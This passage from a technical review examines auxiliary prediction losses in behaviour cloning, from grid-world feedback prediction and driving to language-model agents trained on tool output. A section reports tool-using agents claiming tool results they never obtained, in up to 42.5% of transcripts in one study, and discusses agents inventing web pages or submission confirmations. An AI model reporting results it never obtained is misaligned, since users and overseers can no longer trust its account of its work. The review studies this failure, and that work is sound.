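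The only large gain was for the language version on instruction sequences, where the agent has learned simple pairs of commands and must follow longer combinations joined by "and", "then" and "after". Prediction raised its success rate from 59.1% to 66.1%. Without that test, the language version's average gain would be 0.2 points.

Other parts of the method improved success far more than prediction did. Plain cloning of the planner's own episodes succeeded 33.1% of the time on average. Switching to the mixed data without feedback raised this to 39.1%, almost entirely because success on instruction sequences rose from 10.0% to 44.4%. Letting the policy read comments raised the average to 62.8%, and having it predict them as well brought it to 64.1%. Prediction therefore accounts for 1.3 of the 31 percentage points between plain cloning and the full language version, and 0.4 of the 33 points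 between plain cloning and the scalar version.

More frequent feedback helped a great deal. In a preliminary comparison, an agent that read returns based only on final success completed 13.7% of missions, hardly more than the 12.7% for an agent with no feedback. Adding rewards for subgoals and penalties for failed actions raised success to 69.5%, without a prediction head.

Prediction also made successful routes a little shorter. The average route fell from 241% of the planner's length to 234% in the language version, and by similar amounts in the scalar and combined versions. These averages cover only the missions that an agent completed, so they aren't strictly comparable between agents that completed different missions.

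### How large a difference the tests can detect

McCallum and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting weights and ran each of the five networks on 128 missions per test task. That makes 640 trials. If they were independent and the true success rate were 64%, the standard error on one task would be

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 640) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. A difference between two versions has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.7 points. On a single task, then, a difference has to exceed about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

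Averaging over several tasks reduces the standard error. If we count each of the six tests as one task, the standard error for a difference in the overall average would be about 1 point. The gains of 0.4, 1.3 and 1.0 points are all within two standard errors of zero. The 7-point gain on instruction sequences is more than two standard errors from zero, even if we treat that test as a single task.

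This calculation leaves out the variation between training runs. Two networks with identical settings but different starting weights can differ by several points, and running them on more missions doesn't average that out. If the five networks in each group had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 3.2 points from this variation alone. The 7-point gain would then be just over two standard errors. It is also the largest of 18 differences, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to overstate the true effect. If all versions faced the same 128 missions, though, some of the chance variation would cancel out and the comparison would be more precise than calculated.

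### Repeated actions, nonsense and silence

To imitate a hardware fault, McCallum and colleagues used "sticky" actions. At each step, there was a fixed probability that the environment replaced the agent's chosen action with its previous one. An agent that has just turned to face a ball and tries to pick it up might turn again instead and end up facing a wall. The agents had trained on the same kinds of missions, but the room arrangements were new.

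The language version with prediction retained 75% of its nominal success, and McCallum and colleagues call prediction "paramount" for this version. The scalar version did equally well with or without prediction. The combined version with prediction retained the most, 78%, while the baseline trained on the mixed data without feedback retained less than 70%.

The gap between 75% and 78% is too small to mean much. Two agents with a nominal success of 70% would complete 52.5% and 54.6% of missions under sticky actions. With two tasks and 640 trials on each, both retention figures would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The stronger evidence is that the language version needed prediction to match the scalar version.

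Other tests changed only the comments. The agent received random English sentences at random moments in one test and no comments in another. In both, performance collapsed for the language version, with or without prediction, and for the combined version without prediction. The combined version with prediction kept 70% to 80% of its nominal success.

This is the clearest benefit of prediction in the experiment, but it only repairs a weakness that the method introduced by giving the policy comments as input. The combined version also kept its requested return throughout, so it still had one of its two feedback signals.

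Agents trained with comments don't always come to depend on them. In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum and colleagues trained agents to read comments but not to predict them, then tested the agents with either real comments or a fixed placeholder. Average success was lower with real comments in six of seven versions, on both familiar and unfamiliar missions. The researchers suspected this was because the comments at test time differed too much from those in training. The training data may also explain why these agents relied so little on comments. It came from an agent that acted at random, ignoring the last comment, so a network imitating it had little to learn from comments. The planner in FOSSIL responds to what has just happened, so comments are much more useful for predicting its actions.

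### Does the policy anticipate consequences?

McCallum and colleagues explain the sticky-action result by saying that prediction lets the agent "robustly anticipate the outcome of a given action", even one it didn't choose. They also hoped that the policy could fall back on an internal world model when no feedback arrives. Their results support this only in part.

The language version with prediction collapsed when the comments stopped, which suggests that its policy hadn't learned to fill in missing comments for itself. The combined version coped, which fits the idea that its hidden state already contains much of the information in the next comment. But McCallum and colleagues don't report how accurately any of the heads predict feedback, so we don't know whether the robust agent predicted comments better than the one that collapsed. Feeding the head's own predictions into the policy in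 place of the missing comments would be a more direct test.

The results of the six tests also suggest that prediction does not help by teaching the agent a model of physical consequences. In the two tests that change the rooms, the feedback concerned only actions with no visible effect, such as walking into a closed door. A model of what actions do should help most here, but prediction lowered success in five of the six comparisons, by 1.4 points on average across all six. In the four tests that change the instruction, the feedback concerned subgoals and wrong objects, and prediction raised success in 11 of 12 comparisons, by about 2 points on average. Most of these differences are too small to trust individually, and the agents in the room tests trained on different tasks, but the split is still hard to explain with a world model.

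Prediction may instead help the agent keep track of its progress through the instruction. The comments state whether the agent has completed part or all of the mission, so predicting them requires information about which subgoals remain. This would explain why the largest gain came on instruction sequences. It also fits the finding that the language version with prediction left fewer missions half finished.

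Yu proved that prediction changes nothing with unlimited demonstrations and perfect training, so it might help more when data is scarce. McCallum and colleagues repeated the colour-and-shape test with a quarter of the data. Prediction changed success by +1.4 points for the scalar version, +1.3 for the language version and −3.5 for the combined version. With all the data, the changes were −0.2, +1.7 and +1.4. These results show no sign that prediction helps more with less data, though differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

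Most of the improvement over plain cloning has a simpler explanation, which is that feedback helps the policy sort good actions from bad ones in the mixed data. The rules that generate the feedback use privileged information from the simulator, and the comments give the agent information it would otherwise have to work out from the picture, such as that it has just picked up the wrong object. The language version still receives these comments during the standard tests, so part of its advantage over the baseline comes from having more information at each step.

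Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) show in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* that separating productive actions from unproductive ones can help even when the policy isn't trained with a prediction loss. They ran a policy trained by behaviour cloning, asked a large language model which of its steps had been productive, and used the answers to train a small separate model to make the same judgement. The policy then imitated only the steps that this model judged productive. It outperformed behaviour cloning in a street-navigation task, a text-based science game and a simulated kitchen. One round of adapting the policy to new environments with the small model raised task completion by 3.5 to 12 percentage points.

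Critiques can also include the correct action. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) trains continuous-control policies with a loss based on written critiques, and reports consistently better results than imitation and offline reinforcement learning baselines. Its critiques describe progress and failures and suggest corrective actions. A policy that improves under this loss may have learned what to do from the corrections, without learning to predict the effects of its own actions.

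Every agent in FOSSIL that predicts feedback also reads it as input. The best way to isolate the effect of prediction would be to add an agent that predicts comments or rewards during training but chooses its actions from the instruction, images and past actions alone. This would show whether feedback prediction works purely as an auxiliary loss.

### Predicting comments that are absent at test time

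*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this comparison, but uses reinforcement learning instead of cloning. The learner is a language model with 8 billion parameters, which is trained on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. In training, the learner answers a question, a much larger model comments on the answer, and the learner tries again. At test time, the learner gets one attempt and no comments.

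Their auxiliary loss trains the learner to predict the text of the comment from the question and its own answer. They subtract this loss, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward that training maximises. The most useful baseline received the same kind of comments between attempts but didn't learn to predict them. Prediction raised accuracy from 35.2% to 88.0% on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about who is lying, and from 38.4% to 90.5% on shortest-path puzzles. The gains in mathematics were smaller. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 52.3% to 56.7% with one training set and from 57.8% to 63.6% with another.

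These effects are many times larger than those in FOSSIL, and sparse reward is a likely reason. Song and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a model with an initial success rate of ε₀ learns from a fixed set of its own answers. It needs on the order of 1/ε₀ attempts to reliably estimate which way to change even one feature. The untrained model solved 5.8% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, or about one in 17. A reward-only learner gets very little information from a failed answer, while a comment on that answer can pinpoint the mistake. The analysis also shows that, if the comments are varied enough, predicting them trains features that the reward hardly affects early on.

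Behaviour cloning already has a target at every step, so this argument doesn't apply to it. The commenting model was also about 30 times the size of the learner, so the learner may have picked up some of the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems by learning to predict its critiques. Song and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and didn't disturb the learner's inputs or actions.

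They did, however, use the predictions. The learner can write comments itself, so they let it criticise and revise its own answers for up to five rounds. Models trained to predict feedback improved more from this than models trained on reward alone, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds. FOSSIL's policies can't do the same because they never receive their predicted comments as input.

### Predicting the next image

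McCallum and colleagues also tried observation prediction. They added a head to the no-feedback baseline and trained it to predict the encoder's features for the next image, using cosine distance as the loss. The success rate went from 14.1% to 14.4%.

They suggest that this loss provides little training signal in the grid world. The objects are blocks of flat colour, and moving forward or picking something up changes at most two cells, about 3% of an 8-by-8 room. Turning, however, can hide or reveal much of the scene at once. They expect a more realistic first-person view with finer actions to be a better test.

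Unlike the sentence encoder, the image encoder was trained together with the policy, so it may also have made the target easier to predict by giving different images similar features. McCallum and colleagues tried image prediction on a baseline that failed about 86% of its missions, and they didn't report how it performed with sticky actions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how next-image prediction would affect a competent policy, or robustness.

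## Smaller experiments in driving, games and simulated control

FOSSIL's test of image prediction used very simple pictures and a policy that failed most of its missions. Other researchers have tried similar losses on policies that take more realistic images as input or control simulated robots, usually training the networks from scratch. The studies from 2019 to 2023 used networks that are small by current standards, but they show how much the benefit of an added loss depends on the baseline.

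### Speed prediction in a driving policy

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, cloned an expert driver in the CARLA simulator. The expert was a program that could read the simulator's internal state. The policy received a single camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and controlled the steering, throttle and brake. By default they trained it on 10 hours of driving.

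Their policies suffered from what they call the inertia problem. When the expert's car is stopped at a red light, it is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so the network can learn that zero speed means no throttle. A policy that learns this may never start again once the car stops. This is a form of causal confusion, in which the speed reading has the same role as the dashboard indicator that lights up when a driver brakes.

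To counter this, they added a head that estimates the car's speed from the image features alone. Because these features don't include the speed reading, the head can only do well if the features capture visual cues to speed, such as free road ahead, a bend or the state of a traffic light. They hoped the policy would then rely more on these cues and less on the speed reading. The head estimates the car's current speed, so it doesn't learn what an action will do.

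The comparison used the same network with and without the speed head. Each test drive counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time without a serious collision. The table shows success rates in per cent, first without speed prediction and then with it.

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 → 97 | 98 → 96 | 60 → 66 | 66 → 90 |
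| Regular | 72 → 83 | 69 → 77 | 42 → 49 | 54 → 56 |
| Dense | 28 → 42 | 27 → 47 | 12 → 23 | 13 → 24 |

Speed prediction raised success in 11 of the 12 cells. The average gain was 10 percentage points in the training conditions and about 10 in the unfamiliar ones. Average retention across the unfamiliar conditions therefore rose only from 77% to 79%, so the policy drove better in general but was not much less sensitive to new surroundings.

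The baseline was fairly strong, as the network beat an earlier cloned policy in all 12 conditions even without speed prediction. But chance in training could explain some of the gains. The figures in the table are averages over three runs of the benchmark, which account for randomness in the simulator but not for differences between training runs. When Codevilla and colleagues trained the full model 12 times with different random seeds, they estimated the variance in its success rate at 4% on empty roads, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic. An 11-point gain in dense traffic could easily come from the choice of seed. In a separate comparison with different amounts of training data, the network with speed prediction also did better in the new town and weather.

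The inertia problem persisted with speed prediction and got worse with more data. On empty roads in the new town and weather, the model with speed prediction succeeded on 91% of drives after training on 10 hours of driving, but only 55% after 100 hours. The share of drives that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. More hours of ordinary driving include many more examples of stationary cars staying stationary, and the loss can't prevent the action head from using that pattern.

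### Recognising objects in a virtual playroom

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) trained agents to follow everyday-language instructions in a three-dimensional playroom full of toys and furniture. To generate the data, people worked in pairs. One typed an instruction or question, such as a request to lift a particular toy, and the other carried it out or answered. The group collected 610,608 of these episodes and trained on about 90% of them.

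The agent was trained with two auxiliary losses in addition to cloning. In the first, a classifier decides whether an image and an instruction come from the same episode. If the instruction is to lift a red robot, for example, there is probably a red robot near the centre of the image. In the second, the network decides whether a named object, such as a yellow duck, is in view. The simulator supplies the correct answer. Both losses concern what is in the scene now, so neither trains the agent to predict the future.

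Human raters judged about 10,000 episodes per agent and found that the plain clone completed 20% of its tasks and the clone with both losses 37%. With that many episodes, the gap isn't sampling noise. However, the group trained only two networks of each kind and evaluated the better one. In automatically scored tests, success at lifting a named object rose from 13% to 55%, while success at placing one object near another rose from 14% to 19%. The losses helped most where the agent mainly needed to recognise the right object.

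These results complicate the argument that cloning needs auxiliary losses less because every step has an action label. In the playroom, most labels carry little information. People often did nothing for long stretches, and the agent had to produce a word at only about six of the roughly 2,000 steps in an episode. The auxiliary losses gave the network information about objects at every step. When the agent gave the instructions, 66% of them correctly named a coloured object in the room with these losses, up from 24% without them.

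The group also tested a new combination by removing every episode that contained an orange duck, about 23,000 episodes. An agent trained on the rest could handle orange ducks almost as well as one trained on everything. Both agents were trained with the auxiliary losses and with reinforcement learning from a network that scored how human their behaviour looked, so the test doesn't show whether the losses helped. The group didn't disturb the agents' actions either.

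### Image augmentation as a baseline

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes randomly altering images for the network that judged the agents, but not for the cloned policies. This technique, called image augmentation, can include shifting, cropping or rotating each training image while keeping the expert's action the same. It takes little compute and gives the network information that the recordings lack, namely that small changes in appearance don't change the right action.

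Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, tested whether auxiliary losses add anything once a clone has this advantage. They used ten tasks, including games, simulated robots and moving shapes around a board. There were five training objectives:

- predicting the next frame from the current frame and action
- predicting the action from the frames before and after it
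- reconstructing the current frame
- matching two altered copies of the same frame
- matching a frame with the one that follows it

The researchers used each objective either for pretraining, before training the whole network by cloning, or as an auxiliary loss during cloning. They trained at least five networks per condition.

On average, the added objectives beat plain cloning significantly, but well-tuned augmentation alone gave the same benefit. In one task, where a simulated cheetah must run fast, the plain clone scored 617 and the clone with augmentation 690. Pretraining on inverse dynamics gave 669, while pretraining on next-frame prediction gave only 482. Chen and colleagues marked an objective as significantly better than the augmented clone if it passed a one-sided test, without correcting for multiple comparisons. This made it easier for an objective to appear helpful by chance,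 which strengthens their conclusion that the objectives did not improve on augmentation.

Three of the tasks came from MAGICAL, a benchmark that trains a policy in one version of a task and tests it in versions with different appearance or dynamics. For these tasks, Chen and colleagues also trained the auxiliary objectives on recordings of random actions, which can have consequences that an expert's actions never do. This should have favoured prediction, but they concluded that the objectives had limited value across the settings they tested.

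FOSSIL and Codevilla et al. both compared their losses with clones that didn't rely on augmentation. Codevilla et al. had found augmentation less important in their driving experiments than earlier work reported, so augmenting the clones' data may not have closed the gap. The playroom result is harder to interpret, because augmentation might have provided part of the improvement without any labels from the simulator.

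### Inverse dynamics with few demonstrations

A prediction loss may be more useful when there are many demonstrations of other tasks but only a few of the target task. Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023), in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, studied this case with six datasets, mostly of simulated robot manipulation. They trained an image encoder on many tasks, by default using 450 to 10,000 demonstrations. They then froze the encoder and trained a small policy on top of it by behavior cloning, using two to ten demonstrations of a single task.

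Inverse dynamics was the only pretraining objective that consistently beat a policy trained from scratch with image augmentation. Its advantage was largest with the fewest demonstrations of the final task. The other objectives included cloning, predicting the next image, picking the correct next image from several, and matching altered copies of one image. Two encoders pretrained on other image collections also did worse. On tasks like those in pretraining, inverse dynamics matched policies that read the exact positions of objects from the simulator.

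The pretraining data didn't say which task each expert was doing, and this is a problem for cloning. Suppose a dot at position x can move one unit left or right, and half of the experts want to go each way. The expert's action is a = −1 or a = +1, so a network trained with squared error does best by predicting the average, 0, at every position. It can do this without encoding the position at all. Inverse dynamics also sees the next position x′, and the action is

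a = x′ − x

The network now has to encode position to recover the action, but it doesn't need the expert's destination. Predicting the next image also requires position, but the network must learn to reproduce everything else in the image too. In a simplified mathematical model, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that inverse dynamics recovered the ideal features efficiently, while hidden goals could mislead cloning and forward prediction could need much more data.

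Rakelly and colleagues proved that inverse dynamics can discard information about whatever the agent doesn't control. This weakness probably mattered little here, because in most of these tasks the robot has to move objects that respond to it.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also explain why Chen and colleagues found so little benefit. The earlier study used much more data for the final task, which left less for pretraining to add, and it controlled the difference between the pretraining and final tasks less closely. The two results are compatible, but the studies addressed different questions. The policy trained from scratch never saw the large dataset of other tasks, so its worse performance shows the combined value of that dataset and inverse dynamics. The comparison with cloning as a pretraining objective is a fairer test of the loss itself, because both used the same data. The tests measured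 whether the policy could learn a new task or goal from a few examples, and none of them perturbed it.

### Predicting a randomly distant future

In 2025, Lawson and colleagues proposed a loss for policies that receive a goal as well as the current state. Ordinary cloning trains such a policy to output the action recorded in a given state, using a later state from the same recording as the goal. The policy is therefore never trained on a start and a goal from different recordings. If one recording runs from the kitchen to the hall and another from the hall to the garden, the policy is never trained to go from the kitchen to the garden, even though the recordings together cover the whole route.

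Their loss, BYOL-γ, adapts an earlier method called Bootstrap Your Own Latent, in which a network learns to predict its own features. A training step works as follows:

1. Take a recorded state s_t and draw a random number of steps k, where P(k) = (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.99, the average k is 100.
2. Pass s_t and the state k steps later, s_{t+k}, through the same encoder.
3. Have a small predictor estimate the later state's features from the features of s_t and the action taken there. The loss measures the error and treats the later features as a fixed target.
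4. Have a second predictor estimate the earlier state's features from the later ones, and add its error.
5. Multiply the total by a loss weight and add it to the cloning loss.

The cloning loss discourages the encoder from giving every state the same features, because the policy needs to tell states apart to choose the right action.

The random distance connects the method to the successor representation, which records how often an agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. For a policy π, its entry for states s and s′ is

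M(s, s′) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t · 1(s_{t+1} = s′) | s_0 = s, π ]

where 1(·) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at that step and 0 otherwise. Take an agent that walks from A to B to C to D and then stays at D, with γ = 0.5. Starting from A, the entry for B is 1 and the entry for C is 0.5. The entry for D is 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which also comes to 0.5. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and these are exactly the probabilities that BYOL-γ will choose B, C or D as the state to predict. A one-step loss would always choose B, so it would never directly link A with D.

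Lawson and colleagues proved that minimising a simple version of the loss yields a compressed approximation of the successor representation under conditions that include linear features, finitely many states and transitions that are equally likely in both directions. The last condition excludes cases such as a robot that falls over more easily than it gets up.

Features of this kind could help a policy get from the kitchen to the garden. The hall often leads to the garden, so the two places get similar features. A policy in the kitchen that is given the garden as its goal may then act as if the goal were the hall, which it has learned to reach. It has also learned to get from the hall to the garden.

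Two other losses approximate the successor representation differently. A contrastive loss pulls together the features of states from the same recording and pushes apart those of randomly paired states. The kitchen and the garden never appear in the same recording, so this loss only pushes their features apart. A temporal-difference loss updates the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, which lets it connect the kitchen to the garden through the hall. BYOL-γ doesn't make this connection explicitly, but it doesn't push their features apart.

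### Results on new start-goal combinations

Most tests used simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, that had to walk through mazes. Each maze recording covered at most four cells, and the test routes were longer, so a successful policy had to combine several recordings. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten networks per method, or four for tasks with images.

| Task | Cloning | With contrastive loss | With temporal-difference loss | With BYOL-γ |
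|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 45 | 54 | 64 | 58 |
| Ant, large maze | 3 | 11 | 23 | 19 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29 | 45 | 42 | 51 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Ant with a ball | 24 | 14 | 22 | 25 |
| Ant, medium maze, images | 67 | 52 | 49 | 68 |
| Ant, large maze, images | 24 | 17 | 29 | 26 |
| Moving objects, images | 12 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Average | 26 | 27 | 32 | 35 |

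BYOL-γ improved on cloning by 7 to 22 points in the four mazes without images. The temporal-difference loss did better than BYOL-γ for the ant but worse for the humanoid. With images, BYOL-γ gained only 1, 2 and 5 points, and the contrastive loss made the policy worse in both mazes. Lawson and colleagues tried four loss weights for each method and reported the best one for each environment. This somewhat favours the methods with an added loss, because plain cloning has no such weight to tune.

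On the image tasks, BYOL-γ's gain depends heavily on the choice of baseline. BYOL-γ encodes the current image and the goal image separately, while the standard clone in the table processes them together. When Lawson and colleagues gave the clone separate encoders as well, its average on the three image tasks fell from 34% to 17%. BYOL-γ averaged 37%, which is 20 points above the clone with separate encoders but only 3 points above the standard clone. Most of the 20-point gain therefore makes up for a design that suits plain cloning badly. In the mazes without images, the design made little difference, and BYOL-γ improved on both clones.

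HIQL, the best reinforcement learning method in the comparison, learns from the same recordings by estimating how close each state is to the goal and choosing intermediate goals along the way. It averaged 63% on seven of the tasks, while BYOL-γ averaged 37%, or 45% with intermediate goals added. No method reached any of the distant goals in an even larger maze.

Lawson and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see which mattered. Predicting only the next state lowered the average success rate from 33% to 24% on the seven tasks in this comparison. Removing the action from the predictor's input left the average at 33%, although results for individual tasks changed. BYOL-γ therefore probably helps more by teaching the policy which places lead to which others than by teaching it what each action does. In the mazes, similarity between BYOL-γ's features tracked the true walking distance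 with a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.53 for the temporal-difference loss and 0.32 for the contrastive one. The methods' average success rates followed the same order.

Such a map might help a robot that has strayed from its route, if it ends up somewhere the recordings cover. It would probably help less with a stumble, where the robot must choose joint movements that will restore its balance. Lawson and colleagues didn't push the robots, replace their actions or corrupt their inputs, so they tested neither possibility.

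## Language-model agents that also predict the environment's replies in expert trajectories

A language-model agent can predict observations as text without an extra head, unlike the policies for simulated robots. To add observation prediction to behaviour cloning, a developer only has to include the observation tokens (words or parts of words) in the loss. Most developers deliberately leave these tokens out.

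### Why developers mask tool output

Developers often turn a general language model into an agent by fine-tuning it on transcripts of a stronger agent completing tasks. In an example from NVIDIA's *Multi-Turn Agent (Tool-Calling) SFT with NeMo AutoModel*, a user asks for Apple's stock price, and the agent calls a lookup function with the symbol AAPL. The function returns 150.75, and the agent tells the user the price. The training software joins these turns into one sequence of tokens, and the model learns to predict tokens from the ones before them.

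With loss masking, only the agent's own tokens count towards the loss. In a sample transcript from NVIDIA, these make up 127 of 502 tokens. The model still reads the function's reply, so it can learn to copy a value from it, such as 150.75, into its answer, but it doesn't learn to predict the reply.

In use, the software around the model (the harness) normally stops the model after each function call, runs the function and adds the real reply to the context. The model never needs to write a reply itself, and Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that training it to do so could teach it to "hallucinate the environment", writing what a tool would probably return instead of calling the tool. A web agent might make up the contents of a page, or a screen confirming that a form was submitted. The developer might not notice, because the training loss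 would still fall smoothly.

Other papers give different reasons for masking the environment's replies. *AgentMath* (2025) trains a model to solve mathematics problems by running code, and masks the code's output to stop the model memorising it. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model* (2025) aims to prevent overfitting to text unrelated to the quality of the agent's decisions, though it allows an optional extra loss on observations. *WebDancer* (2025), which trains a web-search agent, cites earlier work as showing that masking generally improves performance and robustness.

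### Do models trained on tool output invent results?

There seems to be no published experiment that trains the same agent with and without the mask and counts how often it invents tool results. The nearest measurement favors training without the mask. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model on function calls alone and another on the same calls plus records of whether calls had passed or failed. They tested both on requests that none of the available functions could satisfy, so the right response was to make no call. The model that also learned to predict results was right 76.3% of the time, and the other 58.1%.

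This test measures unnecessary calls, which are a different error from inventing a reply. The extra records came from earlier runs on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from the additional data. On requests that needed a function, the score fell from 70.7% to 63.4%. This category has a few dozen prompts at most, so the fall could be chance, but it could also mean the model had become too reluctant to make calls. After reinforcement learning, the two models did equally well on the requests that no function could satisfy.

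Agents can invent results for reasons unrelated to the mask. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, the agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of transcripts. This happened largely because the harness let a model write a function call and a final answer in one response, then accepted the answer without running the call. A harness that stops the model after each call would give it much less opportunity to invent results.

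NVIDIA also shows a model inventing a result before any agent fine-tuning. When asked for Apple's stock price, the model wrote a web page giving the price as $135.00 and repeated the page until it ran out of tokens. This doesn't settle the question either, because pretraining normally counts every token in the loss.

Some evidence for masking comes from reinforcement learning. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a search agent averaged 36.1% on seven question-answering tests when the loss excluded the retrieved documents and 34.5% when it included them. *Search-R1* (2025) also reports more stable training and better results with the mask. But reinforcement learning makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Doing this to a retrieved document's tokens doesn't teach the model what the search engine returns, because the engine returned that document whether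 or not the agent answered correctly. These experiments therefore show little about an ordinary prediction loss, and they measure correct answers rather than invented results.

A small supervised experiment found no clear harm from training on observations as well as outputs. In *Impact of prompt masking on LLM agent planning performance*, krasserm fine-tuned one planning model on its own output alone and another on the whole transcript, including instructions and past observations. Their pass rates were 85% and 88%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The simulated environment sometimes withheld all or part of an observation, so both models could cope with some missing feedback. We can't calculate how much performance they retained when feedback was missing, because there was no test in which every observation arrived.

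### Training on the same transcripts without the mask

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, changed only the mask. Their method, ActObs, uses the same model, transcripts and training settings as ordinary fine-tuning, but also trains the model to predict the environment's replies. The loss is

L_λ = −[ Σ_{i∈A} log p(y_i | y_{<i}) + λ Σ_{i∈O} log p(y_i | y_{<i}) ] / ( |A| + λ|O| )

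Here y_i is the i-th token and y_{<i} is everything before it. A is the set of tokens the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and O is the set of tokens the environment returned. |A| and |O| are the sizes of these sets. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary masked fine-tuning, and ActObs uses λ = 1. The model already processes the observations as context, so the extra loss needs no new data, weights or passes through the network.

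ActObs averages the loss over action and observation tokens together, so predicting observations dilutes the imitation signal by reducing the weight of each action token. For a transcript with 550 action tokens at an average loss of 0.4 and 450 observation tokens at an average loss of 0.8, masked fine-tuning gives a loss of 0.4 and each action token has a weight of 1/550. ActObs gives a loss of (220 + 360) / 1,000 = 0.58, and each action token has a weight of 1/1,000.

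Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion weights, for one pass through 50,000 transcripts totaling about 0.71 billion tokens. In the transcripts, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. The terminal's output made up about 45% of the tokens. To predict that output well, a model has to anticipate, for instance, that listing a folder will show a file created earlier.

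They then trained every model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO. The model attempts each task 16 times, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, the model learns nothing from that task. This stage used 2,392 separate terminal tasks and had no observation loss, so ActObs could affect it only through the starting weights.

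### Success with one attempt and with several

Zhang and colleagues report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n would all be failures. For example, an agent that succeeds on 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5% and a pass@4 of 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%. Its pass@16 is 100%, because at least one of the 16 succeeded. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

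Pass@1 is the nominal success rate that earlier sections used. Pass@16 is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep one that worked, but it is little help in judging an agent that gets only one attempt, such as an agent that sends payments.

Zhang and colleagues tested mainly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They also used aider-polyglot, which has 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages, with four attempts at each. None of these tasks appeared in training. The table gives success rates in per cent, plus or minus one standard error.

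| Stage and test | 4B, masked | 4B, ActObs | 8B, masked | 8B, ActObs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only: terminal, pass@1 | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 9.2 ± 0.5 | 7.9 ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning only: terminal, pass@16 | 16.9 ± 1.2 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 24.7 ± 1.2 | 22.5 ± 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning only: code editing, pass@1 | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 4.4 ± 0.5 |
| After GRPO: terminal, pass@1 | 5.6 ± 0.4 | 7.2 ± 0.4 | 12.3 ± 0.5 | 11.0 ± 0.5 |
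| After GRPO: terminal, pass@16 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 19.1 ± 1.4 | 23.6 ± 1.2 | 27.0 ± 1.3 |
| After GRPO: code editing, pass@1 | 9.7 ± 0.6 | 13.9 ± 0.7 | 12.7 ± 0.8 | 14.2 ± 0.8 |

Fine-tuning with ActObs did not improve single-attempt success on Terminal-Bench. The two 4B models did equally well, and the 8B model did slightly worse with ActObs. These results also bear on Verma's objection, because success would probably have dropped sharply if ActObs had often caused the models to invent terminal output. Zhang and colleagues didn't count invented output, so a smaller effect is possible.

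Differences appeared after GRPO. With the 4B model, ActObs led masked fine-tuning by 1.6 points with one attempt, almost three standard errors of the difference. With the 8B model, masked fine-tuning led by 1.3 points with one attempt, but ActObs led by 3.4 points with 16 attempts. That lead amounts to three tasks, as ActObs solved 24 of the 89 at least once and masked fine-tuning solved 21. Both 8B gaps are a little under two standard errors.

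The largest gain was in code editing, where the 4B model's single-attempt success rose by 4.2 points, more than four standard errors. Before GRPO, the model was slightly worse at code editing than the masked model, so a better starting point doesn't explain the gain. At 8B the gain was 1.5 points, which could be chance. Code editing differs from the terminal tasks used in training, so it tests generalisation to new tasks, and this result is the paper's most promising sign that observation prediction makes agents less brittle.

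The standard errors come from resampling the recorded attempts at each task, so they don't include variation between training runs. The results also changed under a second form of reinforcement learning, *ECHO* (2026), which adds an observation loss to GRPO. ActObs no longer helped the 4B model in code editing (9.1% with ActObs against 10.2% without). The 8B pattern on Terminal-Bench reversed, with ActObs ahead at one attempt (11.4% against 9.6%) and slightly behind at 16 (24.7% against 25.8%). The observation loss in *ECHO* may interact with the starting weights, but the reversal makes it harder to conclude that ActObs generally lowers single-attempt success while raising success over many attempts.

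### Which parts of the training matter

Several controls test whether the order of training, the amount of training or the content of the observations explains the results. The table shows the 8B model's success on Terminal-Bench after fine-tuning but before any reinforcement learning.

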